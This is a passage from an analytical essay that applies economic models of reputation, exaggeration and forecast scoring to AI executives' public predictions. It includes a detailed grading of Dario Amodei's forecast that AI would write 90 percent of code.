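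Even a very patient opportunist lies. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, it says "soon" in about three-sevenths of the cases where that is false, the same limit that Pei's sender would choose under a binding contract, even if the respectable company lies much less often. Starting from 50 percent, one lie lowers the company's reputation to about 32 percent, while one honest "not yet" raises it to about 58 percent, so three honest admissions after a lie bring it back above 50 percent.

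The company gets funded in 60 percent of periods, compared with 30 percent if it were completely honest. The investor makes the right choice 70 percent of the time, the same as if they ignored the company and never invested. So a company can have a reputation good enough to raise money, and care about keeping it, while its statements do not improve the decisions of the people who act on them.

Mathevet and colleagues also find that opportunists generally lie more as their reputation improves. At the top of the range, an opportunist lies every time and receivers still believe it, much as an enemy in Sobel's game uses the trust it has built to deceive at the end. In the example, the company cannot start lying every time and still be believed until the investor is at least 71 percent sure that it is respectable. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions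 scandal as anecdotal signs that firms relax their standards after reaching a peak of popularity.

All these senders either tell the truth or lie, but AI leaders can also exaggerate, for example by saying "one year" when they privately expect two. In *Optimal Noise in Asset-Price Manipulation*, Law (2021) argues that such exaggeration can last indefinitely, unlike the outright lies in Benabou and Laroque's model. In one of Law's examples, an insider knows that a share now priced at $9 will be worth $10. The insider buys, exaggerates the good news until the price reaches $11, sells, and then bets on the fall back to $10. This earns $3 a share, rather than the $1 from buying and waiting. Investors who follow the insider's signals know the signals are noisy but still do better than investors who ignore them, at least for the parameter values Law uses.

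However, Law's insider adds noise that is as likely to be downward as upward. AI leaders' errors are more likely to run in one direction, and listeners can easily correct a bias they know about. If a company always announces half the time it expects a project to take, investors can double the announced figure. Exaggeration works only while listeners are unsure how much of it there is, and they can't learn that from a few dated predictions.

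Concern for reputation can even cause exaggeration. In a model by the economists Hong and Scheinkman and a co-author, some investment advisers understand a new technology and others are "old-fogies". The advisers who understand it inflate their forecasts to show that they are not old-fogies. Their motive is good, because investors will do better in future if they know whom to listen to. Smart investors allow for the inflation, but naive ones believe the inflated forecasts, and the resulting bubble is largest when the market has both kinds of investor.

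This pressure is the reverse of the one on Morris's adviser, who avoids saying things that would make him look biased. Which pressure is stronger in AI depends on what listeners most want to find out about a leader. When IBM's Krishna gave a far lower figure than Amodei for the share of code AI could write, some listeners may have thought he was being cautious, and others that IBM had fallen behind. A researcher choosing between laboratories may worry more that a laboratory has fallen behind than that its leader's dates are a year too early.

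### Penalties both sides would rather drop

Even if a miss does reveal a lie, somebody has to impose the penalty. The simplest game in Kivinen and Kuzmics shows how much the receiver can lose because of the temptation to start afresh. The receiver is the same investor, who now gains 1 from each right choice, whether to invest or stay out. The company gains 1 whenever the investor invests.

If the company always tells the truth and the investor believes it, the investor gets 1 per period and the company averages 0.3. If the investor stopped listening for good after a lie, the investor would get 0.7 and the company nothing, so both would rather drop the penalty. A threat survives renegotiation only if the investor does at least as well while punishing as before. But the investor gets the full 1 only by completely believing a truthful company, and a company that is completely believed gains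 by lying.

The investor therefore has to settle for less, with a payoff that can approach about 0.84 at most under the efficient arrangements that survive renegotiation. The company tells the truth, but about 23 percent of the time the investor funds it whatever it says, so it gets funded in 46 percent of periods instead of 30. If the company lies, the investor punishes it for a while by refusing to invest a little over half the time and acting on its word the rest of the time. The investor does no worse during the punishment than in normal times, so they have no reason to end it early. In practice, the punishment would look like harder terms for a few funding rounds.

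The more uncertain receivers are, the more they have to concede to the sender. Kivinen and Kuzmics analyze a case where the sender always wants a higher action and the receiver's loss is the square of the error. If the quantity follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the receiver's best sustainable arrangement is to act as if the truth were about half a standard deviation higher than it is. If investors' uncertainty about the arrival of automated research had a standard deviation of four years, they would act as if it were coming two years earlier than the company had truthfully told them. With a standard deviation of eight years, the gap would be four years.

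These results assume that the receiver has nobody else to ask. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a politician who depends on a long-serving official they can't fire. Investors in AI can take their money to another laboratory, which makes it easier to leave and makes their threat to leave more believable. But competition helps less if the other laboratories exaggerate as well. It also does little for existing shareholders, who have good reason to accept the company's explanation of a missed date if a public loss of trust would halve the value of their shares.

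### A short future

A 20 percent yearly chance that reputation stops mattering was enough to cut the bound on a profitable exaggeration from 9*V* to 2.6*V*, where *V* is the yearly cost of lost trust. Suppose a leader puts the chance that the game ends at 30 percent a year, because transformative AI might arrive or the leader might sell the company. The effective discount factor and the bound are then

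$$d = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.63, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{1-d}\,V \approx 1.7V.$$

A 30 percent chance each year that the game ends is plausible to someone who believes what AI leaders have said in public. Amodei was 70 or 80 percent confident that Nobel-level models would arrive within about two to four years, and a 75 percent chance within four years works out to about 29 percent a year. But that milestone would not necessarily end the game, and a company that reached it might want the public's trust more than ever.

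A short horizon also makes it much safer to exaggerate in predictions with distant dates. Delaying the loss of trust from one year away to three hardly weakens the deterrent for a patient company, but at a discount factor of 0.63 the delay cuts the deterrent by 60 percent, from 1.7*V* to about 0.7*V*. The leader also expects only a 34 percent chance that the game will last three years.

The analysis by Mathevet and colleagues doesn't apply to a sender this impatient. They assume a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + *μ*), where *μ* is the probability that the good news is true. For the investor's 30 percent, this minimum is 0.77, at which one lie gains the sender exactly as much as all the future business it could get by being honest. At a discount factor of 0.63, a lie gains 1 today, while an honest future is worth only 0.3 × 1.7, or about 0.5, so even losing all trust forever would not deter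 the company.

If receivers know that exaggeration goes unpunished, they should stop listening. *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* (Gelsomini) studies a trader who can move prices by announcing trades or making other statements. A trader who gives the future little weight would systematically mislead the market if anyone believed the announcements, so nobody believes them and prices don't move. A known final date has the same effect, however patient the trader is. The market ignores the last announcement, which removes the reason to be truthful in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

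A leader with a short horizon who exaggerates should therefore deceive only people who misjudge that horizon or take forecasts at face value. Law is less reassuring, because in that model an insider with a short horizon can still profit. Investors keep responding to an exaggerated signal as long as it contains some information.

A share offering creates a similar problem for companies with a long future, because it makes one moment worth far more than the years around it. Suppose a company raises $20 billion in a normal year, and its reputation improves its terms by 5 percent, or $1 billion a year. It now plans to raise $60 billion in one offering, and an optimistic date would improve those terms by another 5 percent, so the gain from exaggerating is $3 billion, or 3*V*.

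| Discount factor | Largest gain deterred if receivers punish only exaggerators | Largest gain deterred if honest forecasters miss 40% and exaggerators 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 0.63 | $1.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

Only a patient company whose exaggerations are certain to be discovered would lose enough to be deterred. The values in the right-hand column are lower because exaggerating raises the chance of a missed prediction by only 20 percentage points. In the bottom right-hand cell, even a normal year's fundraising would make exaggeration profitable.

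The temptation is greater when investors learn slowly. In Law's model, when investors have to learn from experience how reliable a signal is, the insider does best by putting a large distortion into a single period, before they can adjust. Law connects this with evidence that manipulation of financial markets clusters around settlement and reporting dates. An offering is an obvious occasion for such a distortion, although securities law gives buyers a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

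### How repeated fundraising restores the future

Those who think reputation deters exaggeration can reply that a company usually still needs to be believed after the moment when exaggerating is most tempting. It will need money after a share offering, and OpenAI's commitments in particular run for many years. A listed company also pays its staff partly in shares, which lose value if investors stop believing its plans. Selling the company does not necessarily protect a founder either, because a buyer will pay less for a company that nobody believes, unless the sale comes before the prediction's deadline.

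Frequent fundraising also discourages exaggeration, since a company that expects to raise money again in six months has more reason to be careful than one that expects never to do so. If a company with an annual discount factor of 0.63 raises money once a year, it will not exaggerate for a gain worth less than 1.7 rounds of trust, assuming that receivers always catch the exaggeration. If it raises money every six months and the loss of trust still begins after a year, the figure rises to about three rounds. How investors have actually treated AI companies that missed their dates is an empirical question.

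The short-horizon argument is also weak because the chance that the game ends depends on whether the prediction comes true. If transformative AI arrives early, an early date was probably right, so there is no miss to punish. The leader should worry about the case where progress is slow, the date passes and the company still needs its investors. Suppose that, of the 30 percent yearly chance of an ending, 20 points come from transformative AI and 10 from a sale. If a miss means that transformative AI is still far off, only the 10 points remain, so the relevant discount factor is 0.81 and the bound rises from 1.7*V* to 4.3*V*.

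Gelsomini's model gives a further reason to expect restraint from chief executives. In the model, traders who are likely to receive inside information again, and who value the future enough, do not bluff when they have none, because a failed bluff would make their later announcements less credible. Traders who are rarely informed bluff more. By this reasoning, the head of a leading laboratory, who will have real news every few months, has more to lose from exaggerating than a commentator with one bold prediction. The guarantee that Fudenberg and colleagues proved is also a reason to expect restraint, since it implies that a sufficiently patient firm can profit from a reputation for honesty whatever the exact payoffs.

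These replies address the horizon much better than they address noise. At the 40 and 60 percent miss rates, a company with a discount factor of 0.9 faces a deterrent of only 1.8*V*. For patience alone to restore the deterrent to 9*V*, the company would need a discount factor of about 0.98, which means valuing trust 30 years from now more than half as much as trust next year.

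## The view that forecasts should be scored and misses not punished

If honest forecasters often miss, punishing misses hurts them as well as exaggerators. People who hold this view conclude that the public should stop treating a miss as an offence. They want AI leaders to make more dated predictions, attach probabilities to them and admit when a prediction turns out to be wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in his October 2025 post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that Amodei's forecast about code was probably wrong, even if it referred only to Anthropic's code. But he was glad that Amodei had made it, and worried that his post would give executives another reason to avoid specific predictions. He therefore promised to go out of his way to praise people who make meaningful short-term predictions.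 He wants predictions that cover the next three to twelve months and have clear resolution criteria. For instance, a company could predict which software tasks AI will complete on its own, or how much AI will speed up its engineers.

In a second post for Redwood Research the following month, Greenblatt illustrated what such predictions would add. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027 but had said little about what it expected to happen before then. Greenblatt constructed a possible path by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, to about 60 percent of its length. On this path, AI makes a company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. Greenblatt himself forecast a speed-up of about 1.75 times at the end of 2026. If Anthropic had published figures like these, observers could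 have begun to compare the two views in mid-2026.

Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei hadn't admitted the miss than that he had made an aggressive forecast. Anthropic plans to reduce catastrophic risk partly by being a company that people trust about what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and denying a miss undermines that trust.

Denying a miss can also reveal more about a forecaster than the miss itself. With the miss rates used earlier, 40 percent for honest forecasters and 70 percent for opportunists, one miss lowers trust from 50 to 36 percent. If honest forecasters deny one miss in ten and opportunists deny seven in ten, a denial lowers trust further, to about 8 percent, while an admission raises it to 63 percent, above the original 50. Opportunists would soon learn to admit their misses too, but the public would then at least have an accurate record.

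### What silence costs

A forecast can be valuable even if it will probably turn out wrong. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to prepare for automated AI research, and will lose $10 billion if it hasn't prepared and the research arrives within two years. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. If the government would otherwise have done nothing, a company that truthfully tells it the chance is 30 percent saves it $2 billion on average, even though seven times in ten the research won't arrive within two years.

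Suppose a miss hurts the company's chief executive three times as much as a hit helps. The chief executive will then name a date only when at least 75 percent sure of it. The government won't hear about the 30 percent chance, or will hear only that automated research "could" come soon, which nobody can check.

Politicians seem to respond to checking in roughly this way. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) report a field experiment they ran with a leading fact-checking organisation. Guriev's *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2023), which discusses an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. For ten weeks the fact-checkers publicly identified false statements by ten of 55 mid-level Italian politicians with Twitter accounts, and left the other 45 alone.

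The targeted politicians made fewer false statements, and the effect lasted several weeks. But they didn't make more true statements, and tended instead to say nothing or make claims that nobody could verify. Ten politicians is a small group, and a false claim about the present is a worse offence than a missed forecast. The experiment gives some support to the case for penalties, since fewer falsehoods is a gain, but it suggests that penalties are better at removing bad information than at producing good information.

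*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) reaches a related result in a theoretical model, where a sender wants acceptance and pays a cost for informing the public. Over a certain range of checking costs, cheaper checking leads the sender to stop disclosing anything publicly, and every receiver ends up worse informed.

### Why an honest adviser might shade the truth

Some of the politicians presumably had falsehoods to hide. More troublingly, honest people may also hold back, like the adviser in Morris's model who avoids saying what biased advisers tend to say.

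Suppose that automation is as likely to come soon as later, and that the adviser's private information is right three times in four. Honest advisers report what their information indicates. Biased ones, who always want the receiver to expect automation soon, say "soon" whenever their information points that way, and half the time when it doesn't. If the receiver starts out 50 percent sure that the adviser is honest, Morris's formulas give:

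| Adviser says | Automation comes | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "soon" | soon | 46% |
| "soon" | later | 29% |
| "later" | soon or later | 67% |

An adviser who wrongly says "later" therefore ends up with more trust than one who correctly says "soon".

If enough honest advisers say "later", the incentive to say it grows, because "soon" becomes a clearer sign of bias and "later" carries so little information that saying it falsely does little harm today. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, advisers convey no information at all in the first period. Greater concern for reputation therefore makes advice less informative in this model, even though the honest adviser cares about reputation only as a way to give useful advice in the future.

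The same comparison of present and future limits how far the argument applies to AI. A laboratory head who thinks automated research is the most important thing governments will ever have to prepare for should be willing to lose some trust by saying so. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect, sometimes leading unbiased experts to take the unpopular position deliberately. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) provides some evidence that incentives of this general kind matter in practice, finding signs that professional forecasters' survey answers are strategically biased.

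Morris's receiver can't promise in advance to reward the adviser for accuracy, though Morris notes that a receiver who could generally would. Advocates of scoring propose roughly this kind of promise, since a rule fixed in advance would give credit for a correct "soon" no matter how many salesmen had also said it.

### Scoring a probability

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 65 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, and the event fails to happen. They gave that outcome probabilities of 0.35 and 0.70, so the second forecaster leads by

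$$\log_2 \frac{0.70}{0.35} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

One bit corresponds to a factor of two in the odds, so someone who had trusted both forecasters' probabilities equally should now favour the second by two to one.

The 65 percent is Greenblatt's reading of Amodei's "three to six months". If Amodei saw a 50 percent chance that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by the midpoint of that range, he might have given about a 65 percent chance of it happening within six months. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over 1 bit, which is a modest loss for Amodei and far from proof of bad faith.

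Judging forecasts only as right or wrong loses most of this detail. A forecaster who said 65 percent gets the same verdict as one who said 99 percent, although the second would have scored more than 6 bits below the forecaster who said 30 percent. Forecasts of 51 and 49 percent get opposite verdicts, although their log scores differ by less than 0.06 bits.

Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected log score. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30 percent but states 65 percent, they score 1.1 bits more than they would have by stating 30 percent if the event happens, and 1 bit less if it doesn't. At a 30 percent chance, that is an expected loss of about 0.37 bits. Understating the chance also lowers the expected score, so the rule doesn't push honest forecasters towards caution.

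Without a stated probability, anyone who wants to score a prediction has to guess one. In November 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. He thought that Anthropic's "we expect" suggested more than 50 percent and its "could" perhaps more than 25, and settled on about 50 for the sake of argument. The choice makes a large difference to the score:

| Probability Anthropic meant | Greenblatt's lead if powerful AI doesn't arrive | Anthropic's lead if it does |
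|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 50% | 0.9 bits | 3.1 bits |
| 80% | 2.2 bits | 3.7 bits |

If the deadline passes without powerful AI, the miss could count against Anthropic a little or a lot, depending on the probability it assigned to its prediction, which it never published. A company that hasn't published a probability can also choose a flattering one afterwards. Greenblatt advises against concluding much from a single miss at around 50 percent, since good forecasters miss half of those, but he advises insisting that the people who made the prediction acknowledge the miss and revise their views.

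### When to ask

The log score rewards honesty only from someone who wants a high score. A chief executive may instead want funding, and state whatever probability attracts it. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, study how to judge people with motives like this. Their example is a politician who watches an election forecaster's predictions during a campaign and then decides whether to hire the forecaster. Every forecaster wants the job and receives private evidence over time about who will win, but good forecasters get more accurate evidence than poor ones.

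If the politician could see the evidence, she would consider its consistency as well as its accuracy, because good evidence mostly points the same way. But a poor forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the first prediction, and can claim confidence they don't have. Deb and colleagues prove that, among rules that don't use randomness, the best one ignores both consistency and confidence. Under that rule, the politician hires the forecaster only if the prediction made at one well-chosen time comes true.

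Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80 percent of the time for a good forecaster and 60 percent for a poor one, and both predict whatever most of their evidence indicates:

| Pieces of evidence so far | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 points |

Deb and colleagues compare this to an exam with one hard true-false question. If students have too little time, they all guess, and if they have too much, they all find the answer. By this reasoning, OpenAI deserves some credit for a correct prediction made eleven months before its September 2026 deadline, but hardly any for repeating it a week before the deadline. A company's record should also grow only when it predicts a different event, not when it restates the same date.

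An evaluator who is willing to make some hiring decisions at random can do better by rewarding early answers. Suppose again that each piece of evidence is correct 80 percent of the time for good forecasters and 60 percent for weaker ones, and that forecasters can see up to three pieces. Under the best rule, the evaluator always hires a forecaster who commits after two pieces and is right. A forecaster who waits for the third and is right has only an 83 percent chance of being hired. This favors good forecasters because their first two pieces of evidence agree 68 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for weaker forecasters.

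These results are for events with two possible outcomes, such as "automated research by March 2028". The question of when automated research will arrive has many possible answers, and a single prediction may not be the best test for that question. Deb and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the evaluator does better by accepting a wider range of outcomes as correct for forecasters who commit early.

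### Too early and too late

Public ridicule tends to fall on forecasters whose dates are too early. Critics know in advance when such a date will pass and can write about the miss when nothing has happened, whereas a date that is too late is proved wrong only when the event arrives, and by then everyone is writing about the event. Someone who told governments to expect nothing before 2040 therefore has less reason than Amodei to fear ridicule, even if automated research arrives in 2028.

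In the government example, however, a false alarm wastes only $1 billion of preparation, while false reassurance costs a net $9 billion. If forecasters fear only raising false alarms, they will give false reassurance too often.

Scoring whole distributions of dates penalizes forecasts that are too early and too late by the same rule. Suppose an early forecaster gives 50 percent to 2027, 30 percent to 2028 and 20 percent to any later time, and a late one gives 10, 20 and 70 percent. If the event happens in 2027, the early forecaster leads by 2.3 bits, and if it happens after 2028, the late one leads by 1.8. Greenblatt accepted the risk of being too late when he published probabilities that could prove too low in a year of fast progress. Against a forecaster who gave powerful AI 50 percent, his 6 percent would lose him far more if it arrived by the forecast date than it would gain him if it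 did not.

### How the record is kept

A score is only as good as the record behind it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of refurbished phones whose public honesty score goes up with every admitted defect but goes down only when somebody detects a lie. If the seller lies about a share *u* of its bad phones and buyers or inspectors detect a share *γ* of the lies, the score settles at

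$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}.$$

In the paper's main example, 30 percent of the phones are good and others detect 30 percent of the lies. The seller then does best by lying about half of the bad phones. Its score settles at 77 percent, although it is honest about only 50 percent of the bad phones. It makes 41 percent more sales than it could if buyers knew how many lies go undetected and allowed for them. If buyers do allow for them, the seller gains nothing by managing its score.

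A scorecard for AI leaders would have the same flaw if it counted only the misses that outsiders could confirm. If a company made ten predictions, and three came true, one clearly failed and six were too vague to judge, it would appear to be right 75 percent of the time, so the scorecard needs to show readers the vague predictions too.

In the earlier example, investors tolerate the company saying "soon" in up to three-sevenths of the cases when that is false. Even with a complete record of statements and outcomes, they can't tell when a "soon" proves false whether the company is staying within that limit. To enforce the limit, they must sometimes punish the company for false statements that were within it, and the company loses something as a result, however patient it is.

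The economists Best and Quigley proposed a different kind of record, the "coin and cup" scheme, which Pei (2020) describes in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, an early draft of the paper on lying costs. In the example, the company privately draws a random number before each statement and may falsely say "soon" only if the number falls in the lowest three-sevenths of the range. Today's investor can't see the number, but all later investors can, so they can detect every breach of the rule and never need to punish an exaggeration it allows.

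Unlike an ordinary record, the scheme would hold the company to a known degree of honesty, though not to complete honesty. But Pei points out that the company has to reveal the number truthfully afterwards, when it would often rather not. According to Arcaklioglu and Eksin, Best and Quigley's published 2024 paper shows that concern for reputation generally can't fully replace a binding commitment.

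The nearest equivalent for AI predictions would be a sealed estimate. On the day a company announced a date, it would give an outside auditor its internal probability of meeting that date, and the auditor would publish the figure after the deadline. If the company missed the date, a figure of 60 percent would mean it had been unlucky or too optimistic, while 15 percent would mean it had misled people. A record of kept and broken promises, which is what customers see in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, can't distinguish those cases.

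Sealed estimates would also help with the problem Morris describes. He notes that concern for reputation can keep advisers honest if they can later prove what their private information was. A company might still give the auditor one estimate and use another for its own planning, so the auditor would also need to see its budgets and hiring plans.

### Scores that nobody acts on

Scoring forecasts won't change what AI leaders say if nobody acts on the scores. In Morris's model, when receivers don't revise their trust, the biased adviser says "soon" every time. A 0.37-bit penalty alone won't deter a company that could gain $3 billion by announcing an optimistic date before a share offering.

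Advocates of scoring can answer that they object to penalties for single misses, and that pay can depend on the scores. Deb and colleagues show how well payments could work. Suppose a forecaster wins $1 million for a correct prediction and pays $4 million for a wrong one. A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time breaks even, while one who is right 60 percent of the time loses $1 million on average. If the stakes are high enough, the poor forecaster's expected loss is greater than the value of the job, and only good forecasters apply. This bet punishes misses heavily, but it doesn't silence good forecasters, because their winnings make up for their losses.

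Such bets would be harder to arrange with chief executives, who can influence both the outcome and its announcement. Attaching money to scores can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. If an investor funds only the company with the better score on one event, and a rival has stated 30 percent, a company that goes higher wins if the event happens, whether it states 31 percent or 99 percent. The investor therefore can't tell from the number how confident the company is. Payments need to rise and fall with the score itself, preferably over many predictions.

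The third view therefore depends on an attentive audience as much as the first does. That audience must respond to calibration and candour, and tolerate a miss by someone who gave honest odds.

### Where the three views part

The sceptics' case is strongest when outsiders can't establish that a prediction missed. The prediction can then do little to affect the forecaster's reputation, and advocates of scoring have nothing to score.

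Those who trust reputation expect investors, customers or recruits to give less weight to a speaker's next date after a clear miss. Sceptics expect them to accept an explanation and carry on as before, particularly if they already own shares in the speaker's company.

If people do react to a miss, the two sides disagree about how the leader's later statements will change. The first view predicts more accurate dates, while advocates of scoring fear that the leader will give fewer dates and say "could" more often. Observers can test this by comparing a leader's predictions before and after a miss to see whether the later ones still include deadlines, resolution criteria and probabilities.

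## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei's forecast about code is a good test of whether outsiders can show that a prediction was wrong. The latest date he gave was September 2025, several people outside Anthropic have tried to grade the forecast, and Anthropic has since published its own figures. Lines of code are easier to count than most of what AI leaders predict. People still disagree about whether the forecast came true, mainly because they disagree about whose code he meant.

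### What Amodei said

Amodei made the forecast while answering a question about jobs. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei used programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. He said "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

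The 90 percent forecast is fairly firm, and its deadline passed on 10 September 2025. The statement about essentially all code is much weaker. Fortune (2025) omitted this distinction in a photo caption, which reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

The context favours a broad reading of "the code", since Froman had asked about employment in general and Amodei went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people can "in every industry". But Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was extrapolating from what he saw at Anthropic.

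He said more clearly that programmers would still decide what an application is for, choose its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive as long as such tasks remained. So he did not predict that companies would lay off nine in ten engineers within six months, and he later complained that people had understood him that way.

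### How he described it afterwards

In September 2025, as the deadline passed, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. That is a wide range, because people write three times as much of the code at 70 percent as at 90. He added that people thought his prediction had been proved wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

The following month Amodei discussed the forecast on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Amodei said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was the case "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

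The correction makes a large difference. For example, if half of the code came from teams at 90 percent and the other half from teams at 40 percent, the company's average would be 65 percent. But journalists mostly reported the first answer. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported that Amodei had confirmed his prediction had come true at Anthropic and several partner companies.

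Amodei discussed the forecast again in early 2026, in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He now said the forecast was about "lines of code" and that "That happened, at least at some places", citing Anthropic and many users of its models. He also called it "a very weak criterion", since a company can have AI write 90 percent of its lines and still need most of its engineers.

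### What share of Anthropic's code AI was writing

Greenblatt published his check for Redwood Research a little over seven months after the forecast. He charitably took "the code" to mean Anthropic's code, and drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that Claude was writing about half of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90 percent.

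Greenblatt also supplied a criterion for resolving the forecast, which Amodei had left out. He counted code of the kind Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, and excluded code that AI models produce during training. He probably would not count scripts that someone runs once and throws away. With those included, he thought Claude's share was closer to 90 percent than to 50, though hard to measure. An Anthropic employee had claimed 90 percent at The Curve, an AI conference, and Greenblatt judged that claim "straightforwardly false".

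These estimates came from one well-connected outsider, and readers could not check the conversations they were based on. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in an official document, such as the technical report that accompanies a new model. He thought the company had more safeguards against false statements in such documents.

For some months the public had only conflicting remarks. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. An Anthropic spokesperson told her the figure was between 70 and 90 percent.

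Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, finally gave a figure with a stated method. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, its share had been "in the low single digits". So if Amodei's forecast was about his own company's merged code, he was predicting roughly a thirtyfold increase in that share within six months. Outsiders did not learn how low the starting point was until fifteen months after he spoke.

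According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been giving higher numbers because their estimate of "90% or more" included scripts and experimental code. The footnote adds that the measured figure is conservative, because Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work and because ordinary software, rather than a person, generated some of the remaining lines.

Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent would amount to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People who now spend their time directing Claude are unlikely to be typing more than before. For the part that Claude did not write to have merely stayed level, Claude's share would have to be

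$$1 - \frac{1}{8} = 87.5\%.$$

So the true share may already have been close to 90 percent in May, although Anthropic's published measurement does not establish that.

The press again preferred the larger number. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gave both figures but put the leaders' estimate in the headline. In October 2026, after Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) said Claude was writing 90 percent of "Claude's code". That phrase could mean all the code the company merges or only the code of its products. The Claude Code team had already reported about 90 percent for its own product in January.

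If the October figure does refer to merged code, it fits the earlier ones. Between Greenblatt's check and May 2026, the ratio of Claude's lines to all other lines rose from about 1 to at least 4, doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, it would have been about 2.5 in March 2026, a share of a little over 70 percent, and reached 9, or 90 percent, around September 2026.

### Why lines of code are a weak measure

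Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

A large share of AI-written code can go with a small gain because engineers do much else besides writing code. Suppose they spend 40 percent of their time on it and AI takes over 90 percent of that, with no extra time needed for checking. They save 36 percent of their time, so they can do

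$$\frac{1}{1-0.36} \approx 1.6$$

times as much work. Greenblatt guessed that 90 percent at Anthropic would mean a gain of less than two times, partly because AI makes it cheap to produce code of very little value. One of his readers objected that this could hardly be true of merged code unless Anthropic had let its standards fall, and expected a gain of at least four times.

Anthropic's data partly support both of them. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

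### Grading the forecast

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as "the code" and on the date at which it is checked. The dates considered include May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, because Anthropic's measurement is for that month.

| What counts as "the code" | September 2025 (6 months) | March 2026 (12 months) | May 2026 (14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | False: roughly 20–40% | False: perhaps 30% | False: still far below 90% |
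| Merged code at Anthropic | False: about half | Probably false: a little over 70% | Close: more than 80% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Unclear: nearer 90% than 50% | Probably true, but unmeasured | Probably true: leaders estimated 90% or more |

Only the September 2025 column grades the forecast as Amodei made it. The later columns show how late it was.

As a claim about all code worldwide, the forecast was wrong at all three dates, and outsiders could establish this without Anthropic's help. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* acknowledged that nobody could easily measure the AI share across all industries. But Google had reported a share of just over 25 percent in late 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive had guessed 20 to 30 percent for his company in April 2025. Those figures were months old by September, but no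 plausible growth would have raised them to 90 percent. The Information asked Claude about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

The closest thing to an independent measurement is a January 2026 study in the journal *Science*. Nolan reports that it found AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and a smaller share in other countries. Python on GitHub is only a sample of the world's code, but it would have to be very unrepresentative for the true figure to be 90 percent.

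No comparable worldwide figure exists for May 2026, but it is very unlikely that AI wrote 90 percent of the world's code. Suppose AI wrote 95 percent of the code at companies that work the way Anthropic does, and 30 percent everywhere else. For the worldwide share to reach 90 percent, those companies would have to produce twelve of every thirteen lines. Even if each of their engineers produced eight times as much code as other engineers, they would need to employ 60 percent of the world's programmers. Google, which was not slow to adopt AI, said in 2026 that AI generated half of its new code.

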